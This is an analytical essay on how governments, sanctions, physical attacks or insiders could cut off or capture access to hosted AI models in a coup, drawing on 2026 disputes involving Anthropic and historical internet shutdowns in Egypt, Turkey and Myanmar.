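According to Anthropic's own tests, defenders could have done the security work in Amazon's demonstration just as well with one of these models. Anthropic used this to argue that the order was unnecessary. It also implies that defenders lost little from the order for tasks of that kind. Defenders who had Mythos 5 probably lost more, since Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

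Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so few institutions could have reorganised their work around it. Legion nevertheless told the court that losing it threatened the company's survival. Taking away a model that courts and ministries had used every day for a year would do much more damage.

In the terms of the four premises, the June order lowered *D*, the ability of the best models that defenders could reach, by about one generation. A usurper who relied on a weaker open-weight model would still have been behind. To remove the defenders' lead, he would have had to stop at least four American developers from serving both their current and older models, which might have taken only four letters. But the case for the June order depended on a model's unusual hacking ability, and it would be hard to make the same case against a model like Haiku 4.5, which companies had been using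 for ordinary office work. Even if the usurper didn't care how weak his case was, the companies' lawyers probably would, and each additional company he wrote to would make it more likely that one of them refused or delayed.

### Whose signature is on the order

Anthropic complied because it accepted the Commerce Department's authority, and nobody doubted that Lutnick was the Commerce Secretary. The company had publicly argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, though through a fair and transparent process that Congress had set out in law.

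A president trying to escape the control of courts and Congress would control the Commerce Department from his first day. He could use the June procedure as it stands, and a company would find it hard to tell an abusive order from a genuine one when the letter is secret and the threat classified. Officers who had just occupied the capital would be in a weaker position, because they would need the Commerce Secretary to sign for them or have to persuade a company in another city that their own orders were now law. The company might wait if their authority was in doubt for a few hours.

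The June case therefore supports the premise best for an executive coup, where speed usually matters least, and less well for a military coup. A president who acts suddenly, for example by suspending the legislature overnight, is worrying because he would have both the legal means and a reason to use them immediately.

A usurper outside the United States has no authority to send such a letter. His opponents could still lose access because of a decision in Washington that had nothing to do with them, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June.

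### Access returned by permission

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent another that exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, so for a few days selected organisations could use the model with fewer safeguards while the public could not use the more restricted version.

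This was reasonable as security policy, since the government knew the selected users, who had urgent defensive work to do. The same procedure would be dangerous in a contest for power, because a usurper could cite a threat to switch a model off for everyone, then restore it to the ministries and companies that supported him.

Accounts differ on when the shutdown ended because the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Tuesday 30 June, but Anthropic turned Fable 5 back on for users worldwide on Wednesday 1 July. Rasser's count of 18 days runs to 30 June. Access to Mythos 5 took longer to recover, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to extend it to the other Glasswing partners.

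Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to check requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also stopped more harmless requests during routine programming. When this happened, Anthropic told the user and passed the request to Opus 4.8. Defenders who used Fable 5 to look for weaknesses in their own software probably got more refusals than before.

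Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear how much of this resulted from the order, because the company had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. Executive branch officials will now see some frontier models before courts or legislators can use them.

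### Review before release

The White House had begun to formalise such early access ten days before the letter. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the order told the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". It also told them to design a voluntary framework through which developers would let the government examine such models for up to 30 days before release.

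Government testing before release was not new. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give a federal standards agency access to major new models. The order gave security agencies a larger role in this testing but expressly ruled out any mandatory licence. A Just Security analysis pointed out that the order invoked no law that could support such a licence, and predicted that courts would immediately block a permit system imposed without one.

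OpenAI was the next developer with a frontier model to release. It announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. At the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. According to the consultancy RANE (2026), the company said that government control over access should not become the long-term norm, but that cooperating was the best way to a wider release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

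Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events add up to a licensing system Congress never authorised. No single step created a licence, but the government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. Conner doubts that a request to OpenAI was voluntary when the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view of the executive order by 26 June.

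Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He is more worried about the choice of trusted partners. He suggests that before an election, the government could secretly decide that the Republican National Committee qualifies for early access to a new model and the Democratic National Committee does not. There is no evidence that anyone has done this. But a few weeks' advantage could matter in a short contest, and the party without access might not know that its opponents had it.

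Conner's description fits the results better than the procedure. A company that is refused a licence can challenge the refusal in court. OpenAI agreed to a request, so a customer who wanted GPT-5.6 on 26 June had no government decision to challenge, whereas Legion had an order to sue over. For a usurper, such informal pressure would be slower and less certain than a letter, but it would leave less for a judge to overturn. It works best on models that are not yet released, so defenders would lose an improvement they had never used and might hardly notice the loss.

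Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework was ready by its 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had read it or when companies would start to use it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal publication Lawfare, which models the framework covered and whether participating developers could share their models with foreign governments.

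Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the concentration of presidential power, went to court to obtain the documents (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It reached an agreement with the administration in September, but in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy is justified, because attackers could learn from the details of a hacking test. The case for secrecy seems weaker for the rules on who may use a model and when. Without seeing those rules, a court or newspaper that is refused a new model cannot tell whether the government has treated it like everyone else.

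## How else can a provider be coerced, seized or put out of action?

The June order worked because Anthropic accepted it as law. Governments have also put pressure on providers by blacklisting an AI developer, threatening to make it supply them on their own terms, and imposing sanctions that led a software company to cut off customers. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. None of this was part of a coup, and the sanctions and drones interrupted ordinary cloud services, not frontier models. But these cases give some idea of how fast each method works and whether it gives control of a provider or only stops the service.

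| Method | Who could use it | Speed in the known case | Visibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting a developer | A president or defence secretary | Hours at most of the agencies that banned it; 180 days allowed at the Pentagon | Public announcement | Government users lost service; the developer stayed independent |
| Forcing a developer to supply the government | A president, under a Korean War law | Three-day deadline, never enforced | In the press within a day | Would have won partial control |
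| Sanctioning a customer | A government whose rules the provider follows | Ten days from sanctions to cut-off | Obvious to the customer | One customer lost service |
| Attacking data centres | Armed forces | Immediate | Obvious to everyone | Much of one region lost service |
| Deciding from inside | An executive or a few employees | No hostile case known | Possibly hidden | Could deny service or win control |

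### How a contract dispute became a blacklist

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin used emails and sworn statements to reconstruct a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

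On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5pm on Friday to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and end its work with the Pentagon and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on Thursday.

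At 3:47pm on Friday, President Trump told every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic.

That same day, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the government, told other agencies it was withdrawing Anthropic's models from its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed on Saturday and the Treasury on Monday. Officials at these agencies who might one day resist a usurper lost Claude about as fast as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June, although they could still use other developers' models under the ban.

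The same kind of decision can affect courts and legislators. In August 2025 the GSA arranged for Anthropic to supply a government version of Claude to all three branches. If a court gets its model through an executive agency's deal, that agency may be able to end the court's access without acting against the provider.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell to the military and own most of the machines that Anthropic's models run on. If they had obeyed Hegseth's post to the letter, Anthropic's private customers, a far larger group than the agencies' staff, could have lost Claude too. That did not happen, and the formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March excluded it only from work on national security systems. Even so, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model.

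### The threat to compel supply

The Defense Production Act gives the president broad powers over private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers that Hegseth could have used. Under the first, a company must fill the government's orders before anyone else's. The Pentagon uses this power regularly, including for software. The second lets the president force a company to accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War but has hardly used the allocation power since, so its limits are unclear.

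A usurper in the presidency could use the right to go first to slow everyone else down when computing capacity is short. The allocation power, read broadly, might also let him decide which customers get a model at all, while the company's own engineers keep it running. Of the legal tools that the government used or threatened against Anthropic in 2026, this one comes closest to capturing the provider.

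How far the law would support him depends on what he demands. Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad wording arguably favours a government that wants the existing model without the contractual limits. A demand to retrain the model without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because it looks like an order for a new product. Because refusal is a crime, a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

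Hegseth never issued an order, and by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the blacklist, according to Lawfare. Rozenshtein had pointed out that the threat only had to be credible enough to change the company's behaviour, but it did not change Anthropic's. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, but they may have had no objection to them, so we can infer little from their agreement about whether threats work.

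### Seven months in two courts

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each exclusion in a different court. It filed both suits on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government-wide ban, the contractor boycott and one of the designations on 26 March. She made her final ruling on 27 August, six months after the President's post.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The whole official justification was a four-page memo dated 2 March, after both social media posts. The Pentagon official who wrote it called the company hostile, then emailed Amodei two days later that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked, but she found no legal authority for Hegseth's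 boycott and no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

The other designation rested on a 2018 supply chain law that sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April three judges declined to suspend the designation, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon gets AI during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

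On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

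The majority's concern about reliability is serious. Thayer (2026) criticized Lin's decision on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the armed forces cannot plan around a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to apply a label meant for saboteurs, particularly when the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for about two years.

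Law360 reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

The quickest relief Anthropic got came 17 days after it sued and 27 days after the President's post. Officers who seize a capital usually win or lose within hours or days, so even an unusually fast judge would be too late to restore a provider's service. Courts could help more during a slow executive coup. The government obeyed Lin's injunction for more than five months and never asked for an emergency suspension of it. A usurper might not obey, and even one who did could issue orders under two laws, as the Pentagon did, and would need only one of them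 to survive. The Pentagon's second designation stayed in force throughout.

Public coercion like this also warns a usurper's opponents. Within eight days of Anthropic's lawsuit, 149 former judges, a group of retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google had filed briefs supporting the company. A private threat to a company that gives in would not produce this reaction.

### Sanctions and Microsoft's customers

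A government can put pressure on a provider indirectly by sanctioning one of its customers, since companies under that government's jurisdiction face penalties if they keep serving a sanctioned person or organisation. On 6 February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

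Who disconnected Khan is still in dispute. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked his account, but the company's president, Brad Smith, denied that it had stopped serving the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged the official's "disconnection" and said it had been in contact with the court about the matter since February. It denied ever suspending its services to the ICC, but did not specify who took the final step. A Microsoft spokesperson later told British MPs that the court had turned off the email, "not Microsoft". Microsoft then apologised for an inaccuracy in that evidence, according to a summary of The Register's reporting in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. In all these versions, one official lost his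 email account while the court kept its service.

By December 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the news site Justice Info, reports that staff made contingency plans in case Microsoft withdrew altogether, and that work in the prosecutor's office slowed for some months. Americans who serve a sanctioned person risk up to twenty years in prison, so a cautious company may cut off more people than the law requires. The investigations continued, and in October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with German open-source software.

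A whole organisation can lose service, as the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy did in July 2025. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July because Russian companies, including Rosneft, own most of it. According to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025), Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services on 28 July. Nayara, which runs more than 6,750 petrol stations, complained that it could not reach its own data and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. It went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored everything on the morning of 30 July, just before the hearing.

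Microsoft said it was committed to its customers and was discussing "service continuity" with the European Union (also reported in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*, 2025). Microsoft did not publicly explain why it had reversed its decision. Nayara got its service back much faster than Anthropic got its injunction, probably because Microsoft only had to change its mind, whereas Anthropic needed a court to restrain a government.

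Sanctions are attractive to a usurper because they can cut off a single prosecutor and leave colleagues connected, whereas the June order took a model away from everyone. But both Microsoft cases involved foreign customers, so they do not settle whether a president could lawfully do the same to American judges or journalists.

Keeping data centres at home would not remove this risk, because an account can stop working while the data centre behind it runs normally. In February 2026 an MP asked Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, whether Britain should worry about depending on American technology. Milward replied that the company's infrastructure there "is not on wheels", according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). His reply is reassuring about the buildings, but it doesn't address whether customers could lose access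 to their accounts.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides its data centres into 39 regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are separate sites of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. The zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of one another, close enough to exchange data almost instantly but far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one. Customers who spread their work over several zones can normally carry on if one fails.

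This design relies on the zones failing independently. If each of three zones is out of action one day in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, two or more will be out together on only about three days in a million. That estimate doesn't hold if somebody attacks several zones at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several backups that were supposed to be separate.

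On Sunday 1 March 2026, drones struck two AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates and landed near a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in the Emirates went offline, along with one in Bahrain. The blasts damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from fire-fighting systems caused more damage. The failed services included rented computers, file storage and databases, which most other online services depend on. Three large banks, two payment companies and Careem, a taxi and delivery app, reported disruption. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military work there, but AWS would not comment on that.

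Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that on Monday night AWS expected recovery "to be prolonged". By late Tuesday the company said it was making progress in the Emirates, but it still advised customers to move to other regions. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that many could not move because banks, hospitals and government agencies are often legally required to keep their data inside the country. They had to wait for repairs even though foreign regions had room for them. Courts and ministries that would resist a usurper often face similar laws.

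Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, calls the disruption from the strikes localised and limited compared with earlier software faults that brought down AWS services around the world. This fits the evidence better than Christian's description of the disruption as global, since the customers he names are all in the Gulf and the strikes affected three of at least 117 zones. An attacker would have to hit many more sites to stop a large provider. Physical attack is more dangerous in a small country where one cloud region holds all of a provider's local capacity.

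An army could presumably do at home what Iran did to its neighbours. But the attack would also disable banks and ministries that the new ruler needs, and he could not reverse the damage the way he could withdraw a written order.

### Decisions from inside a provider

A chief executive, or a few employees with the right permissions, could also restrict access without outside pressure, because deciding who may use a model is part of a provider's daily business. An engineer who closes an account may have no reason to suspect that the purpose is to silence a court.

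A senior Pentagon official raised a fear of this kind in a sworn statement in March, calling it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later the official no longer made that claim. Lin found that Anthropic had no way to do this. The copies of Claude on Pentagon systems do not change by themselves, and Anthropic cannot reach them, read users' questions or turn them off. To change how they behave, Anthropic would have to supply a newly trained model, which the Pentagon and its cloud companies would test first.

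Ordinary customers have no such protection, since the copy they use stays under the provider's control. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Nobody suspected malice, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The agency could see these refusals, but a hostile insider could interfere in a way that is harder to notice.

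There seems to be no public case of executives at an AI company restricting a model to help someone take power. Colleagues might notice an attempt and object, especially if the company requires several people to approve unusual changes. An insider at one developer also can't control a rival's models. But a single cooperative executive could be more useful to a usurper than soldiers at a data centre, because the executive could keep the service running and choose who can use it.

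### Why a captured data centre may be useless

AWS protects its sites with guards, fences, cameras and alarms. These are meant to stop ordinary intruders, and a military unit could probably take over a building that has no other protection. If the soldiers only want to stop the service there, they need no technical knowledge.

Running the service is much harder than seizing the building. The machines need electricity, cooling, network connections and a steady supply of spare parts. The usurper also needs technicians who know the site, and passwords and encryption keys that may belong to people in another city. Those people can refuse to cooperate, lock the site out of the company's systems and send its customers elsewhere, which might leave the usurper with the chips but no working model.

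Even a government with undisputed legal authority has needed its provider's help. When Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, he announced that the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Much of that time was for replacing Claude in a very large organisation, so keeping one model running would take less help. Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. But the Pentagon had its own technicians, security-cleared contractors and working copies of Claude, and mutinous officers in a commercial data centre would have much less to work with.

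A usurper who already controls such copies is in a stronger position. Suppose a president or general turns against the constitution while Claude is running on classified military systems. According to the evidence Lin accepted, Anthropic could not switch those copies off or see what he asked them. The contract would still forbid some uses, but Anthropic would have no technical way to enforce it. Claude's training might lead it to refuse some requests, as it has refused government users before. The usurper would also receive no later versions without Anthropic's help. But on the first day his model would be at or near the frontier, and closing the commercial services would leave the defenders with something worse.

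## What happened when earlier usurpers took over communications first?

Plotters and embattled rulers have closed telegraph offices, telephone exchanges and broadcasters for more than a century. No usurper is known to have closed an AI provider during a coup, so these cases are the nearest evidence on whether it helps to take over a few intermediaries early.

### Two explanations of why plotters want the radio station

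In *Coup d'État* (2016), a revision of his 1968 handbook, the strategist Edward Luttwak argues that plotters need to hold only one broadcaster, the one people most associate with the government, to establish their authority. They want the other stations silent. He says they don't need to hold the telephone system, but they do need to stop the government from using it to call in loyal troops.

Luttwak thinks that seizing only some of the communications can make a coup fail. In Moscow in July 1918, the Left Socialist Revolutionaries turned on the Bolsheviks, arrested the head of the secret police and took the telegraph office. They cabled all over Russia for political support, but they had not taken the telephone office. Lenin telephoned for troops, who quickly crushed the revolt.

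Davidson based his account of military coups on a book by Naunihal Singh, who also thinks plotters should seize the main station and silence the rest, but for a different reason than Luttwak. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), Luttwak sees a coup as a kind of battle, which the more competent side tends to win, while Singh sees it as a coordination game, in which each officer tries to join the side that most other officers will join. Singh built a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and spent hundreds of hours interviewing people about seven attempts in Ghana, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Most of the officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took.

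A broadcast helps coup plotters because every listener knows that the others have heard it too. If the plotters announce that they have already won, an officer who doubts it may still join because he expects his colleagues to act as if it were true. If enough officers do the same, the announcement comes true. Singh calls this "making a fact" in a passage quoted in Liberal Currents' *Forming an Opposition Media Bloc in the Network Era*. He told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that a coup "has to appear to be inevitable".

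A hosted model serves defenders as the telephone did, by helping a court or a loyal general work out what is happening and what to do next. Taking it away helps a usurper if Luttwak is right, but much less if Singh is right, because losing a model does not persuade any officer that the usurper has won. Even if the usurper captured the model and used it to tell every officer that the coup had succeeded, it would be a poor substitute for a broadcast, because each officer would read the answer without knowing what the others had been told.

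Neither theory implies that whoever controls the broadcaster wins. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that several coups failed although the plotters controlled national broadcasting. Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from one country. Orbach also notes that a coup in Japan in 1936 began well but ended on the order of the emperor, whom the rebels revered. In the Soviet Union in 1991, neither side could silence the other. The plotters had far more force, but Boris Yeltsin's supporters convinced people that soldiers were deserting the plotters, who then called off their attack on the parliament.

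One of Luttwak's cases is especially relevant to a service that runs on distant machines. In April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers and announced their coup over its radio. Most of the army in Algeria waited to see who would win. President de Gaulle, in Paris and out of the generals' reach, appealed for help on television, and the unions and most political parties rallied to him. The waiting soldiers then sided with de Gaulle, and the coup collapsed within days.

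### Egypt in January 2011

In his revised edition, Luttwak concedes that seizing "the radio station" no longer gains plotters much. He also claims that only power cuts can reduce internet communications, and then only gradually. The second claim was already wrong when the edition appeared, at least for a government in office.

On 25 January 2011, Egyptians began mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, who had ruled for nearly thirty years. Robertson (2011), in *The day part of the Internet died*, reported for the Associated Press that the internet in Egypt went dead about half an hour after midnight on Friday 28 January. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, later reconstructed the outage from public records of internet routing. Networks constantly announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach.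 If an operator stops announcing a block, the rest of the world has no route to the computers in that block.

At ten o'clock that evening in Cairo, 2,928 Egyptian blocks were visible from abroad. Shortly after midnight, roughly 2,500 of them disappeared within 20 minutes, and by half past one only 176 remained, a loss of 94 per cent. Egypt had about 23 million internet users at the time.

The government could do this so quickly because only a few large operators had international connections, and most of their cables ran to a single exchange in Cairo that the state telecommunications company controlled. The operators obeyed, and Vodafone, which ran one of the mobile networks, said Egyptian law required it to comply with an order to suspend service. Anthropic similarly accepted the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026.

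One operator, with 83 blocks, stayed connected for nearly four more days, until the evening of 31 January. Its customers included the stock exchange and two large banks, and observers guessed that the government had spared it for their sake. On 2 February the government let the country reconnect, and most of the blocks were back within half an hour.

Mubarak cut nearly everyone off from the internet for more than five days, and the protests grew. He resigned on 11 February and handed power to the military. Dainotti and colleagues think the shutdown may even have brought more people into the streets.

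Muammar Gaddafi could cut off Libya's internet more easily a few weeks later, because one state-owned operator dominated the network and the country's only two undersea cables both landed in Tripoli. On the night of 18 February, 12 of Libya's 13 officially assigned blocks of internet addresses went offline within minutes. The government repeated the blackout the next night, but restored the routes after an hour and kept blocking the traffic itself, apparently to test a method that is harder to detect from outside. It later imposed a blackout that lasted nearly four days. The uprising became a civil war, which Gaddafi lost.

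### The channels that Turkey's plotters missed

On the evening of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army blocked the Bosphorus bridges with tanks and made the state broadcaster announce that the military had taken power. But hundreds of other television channels stayed on air, according to *The internet and the recent coup attempt in Turkey*. Some of the plotters were coordinating in a WhatsApp group, where one wrote around midnight that private stations "must be silenced", in a message quoted by Techdirt. Bellingcat counted two brigadiers and eleven colonels among the group's members, in an analysis republished by the European Press Prize. The chat covered mainly land forces around Istanbul, so plotters elsewhere may have had other plans for the media.

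At 12:24am President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on the private channel CNN Türk by FaceTime, on a phone that a journalist held up to the camera, and called his supporters into the streets. Mosques repeated the call through their loudspeakers all night, as openDemocracy's *Minarets and cell towers are our bayonets* describes. Soldiers entered CNN Türk's studios only after the appeal had been on air for hours. The Strategy Bridge counts CNN Türk among the stations the plotters controlled, which makes its objection to Singh look stronger than it is.

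Erdoğan's government also kept control of the internet. It had often slowed down social media in crises, and Twitter and Facebook were almost unusable early that night. At about 1:30am, the government ordered the telecommunications authority to lift the restriction. Mobile companies friendly to the government gave customers free calls and data. Soon after 2am, television and social media were showing soldiers surrendering.

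No more than a few thousand people demonstrated in each city, and tanks and helicopters could easily have dispersed them. Pictures of the demonstrators seem to have mattered more than how many there were, which fits Singh's theory well. Still, *The internet and the recent coup attempt in Turkey* concludes that the plotters failed mainly because they had so little public support. CFR's *Turkey Has Had Lots of Coups. Here's Why This One Failed* adds that they neglected to arrest the president and the prime minister. An open television channel would have been much less use to Erdoğan if he had been in custody.

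Mubarak could disconnect Egypt from the internet because operators took orders from his government. The Turkish officers had tanks but no authority over the telecommunications regulator, which kept obeying Erdoğan. A usurper who already holds office can probably close a network faster than one who has to capture it, and an AI company is likewise more likely to obey a letter from him.

When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, the internet stayed up. Legislators voted the same night to end martial law, while the public followed events live online. Liberal Currents argues that Yoon's opponents made his failure seem certain within one evening, because commanders could see that their soldiers would not fire on protesters or legislators.

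### Repeated shutdowns in Myanmar

Unlike the Turkish plotters, Myanmar's army began shutting down communications at the start of its coup. Before dawn on 1 February 2021, it detained Aung San Suu Kyi and other elected leaders. By 8 a.m., the monitoring group NetBlocks measured national internet connectivity at about half its usual level. Service recovered later in the day, and opponents used it to organise strikes by doctors and civil servants.

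The army then ordered operators to block Facebook, through which much of the country used the internet. On 6 February, as crowds gathered in Yangon, it ordered a national shutdown that cut connectivity to about 16 per cent of normal and lasted roughly a day. From mid-February it cut off the internet every night. It stopped mobile data in March and wireless broadband in early April, which left only people with fixed lines reliably online.

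Telenor, a Norwegian company that ran one of Myanmar's mobile networks, complied with the orders while publicly objecting to them. It sold the business the following year. Foreign ownership did not protect its customers, because its masts and staff were in Myanmar.

The army's internet shutdowns did not make people accept the coup. Ousted legislators and their allies announced a rival government in April, armed groups formed across the country, and civil war followed. But the army kept the capital and the ministries, and anger over the shutdowns was not enough to reverse the coup. We cannot tell how much larger or better organised the early protests would have been with the internet on.

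### Do shutdowns spread protest?

Navid Hassanpour, then a graduate student at Yale, argued in 2011 that Mubarak's communications shutdown had made the unrest worse, and he published a revised version of the study in 2014. In his account, the blackout disturbed people who had taken no interest in politics, forced them to go out to learn what was happening, and broke one large protest into many local ones that the police found harder to contain.

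This rests on a model in which people protest once enough of their contacts are protesting, and a few start without anyone else. Suppose a man will join if at least half the people he hears from have joined. Online he follows ten friends, two of whom are protesting, so he stays at home. After the shutdown he hears only from three neighbours, so he joins if two of them are protesting and stays at home if none are. The model can therefore also predict that a shutdown reduces protest, depending on where the first protesters live. Slee (2011) was unimpressed by the theory and called it "yet another cascade model of protest".

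Hassanpour tracked where in Cairo people protested each day and found that on 28 January the protests spread from a few central places to many parts of the city. The timing fits his argument, but the 28th was also a Friday, and organisers had already called for marches after midday prayers. Those marches would have started from mosques all over Cairo even without the shutdown. The shutdown hit the whole country at once, so he could not compare Cairo with an Egyptian city that was still connected. Egyptians also still had some access to news. *Egypt's Media Ecology in a Time of Revolution* describes satellite television and word of mouth as important parts of the uprising alongside social media.

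Later quantitative studies had mixed results. Jan Rydzak found that violent protest in India tended to increase during shutdowns, while the effect on peaceful protest was unclear, perhaps because peaceful protest takes more coordination. Anita Gohdes compared network outages in Syria with records of deaths and found that government forces killed significantly more people during the outages. Governments tend to shut down networks when they expect trouble or are planning an offensive, so neither finding proves that the shutdowns caused the violence.

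Internet access probably also helps protest movements in ordinary times. In Arab countries, access to independent media, mainly through the internet, seems to raise a person's chance of joining a protest by about four percentage points, or 28 per cent. This does not contradict Hassanpour, because the internet may help a movement form over months and its sudden loss may still bring people outdoors on a particular day.

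Judging by the research, a usurper has little reason to expect a shutdown to keep crowds at home. There is much less evidence on whether a shutdown hinders the people AI would help most, such as a judge studying a decree or a general checking which units are loyal. Researchers can count protests and deaths, but they seldom have records of the work a shutdown kept officials from doing.

### Cutting the line to a remote model

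A network shutdown also ends access to remote AI, without the usurper having to approach an AI company. An Egyptian court that had accounts with four American developers on a night like that of 28 January would lose all four within the same 20 minutes. The number of foreign providers makes no difference because a national shutdown cuts off every model hosted abroad, whereas the June 2026 order took away two models and left their rivals running.

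Dainotti and colleagues recorded something similar among infected computers in Egypt. Some belonged to a botnet, a group of machines that take instructions from a remote controller. They lost contact with it during the shutdown, missed the start of a coordinated scan of the internet, and joined once the country was back online. Other machines carried a worm that scanned for new machines to infect without needing instructions, and it kept scanning from networks that could still send traffic out. A program that relies on a hosted model would stop working in a shutdown, as the botnet did, but a model on the court's own computer would keep working.

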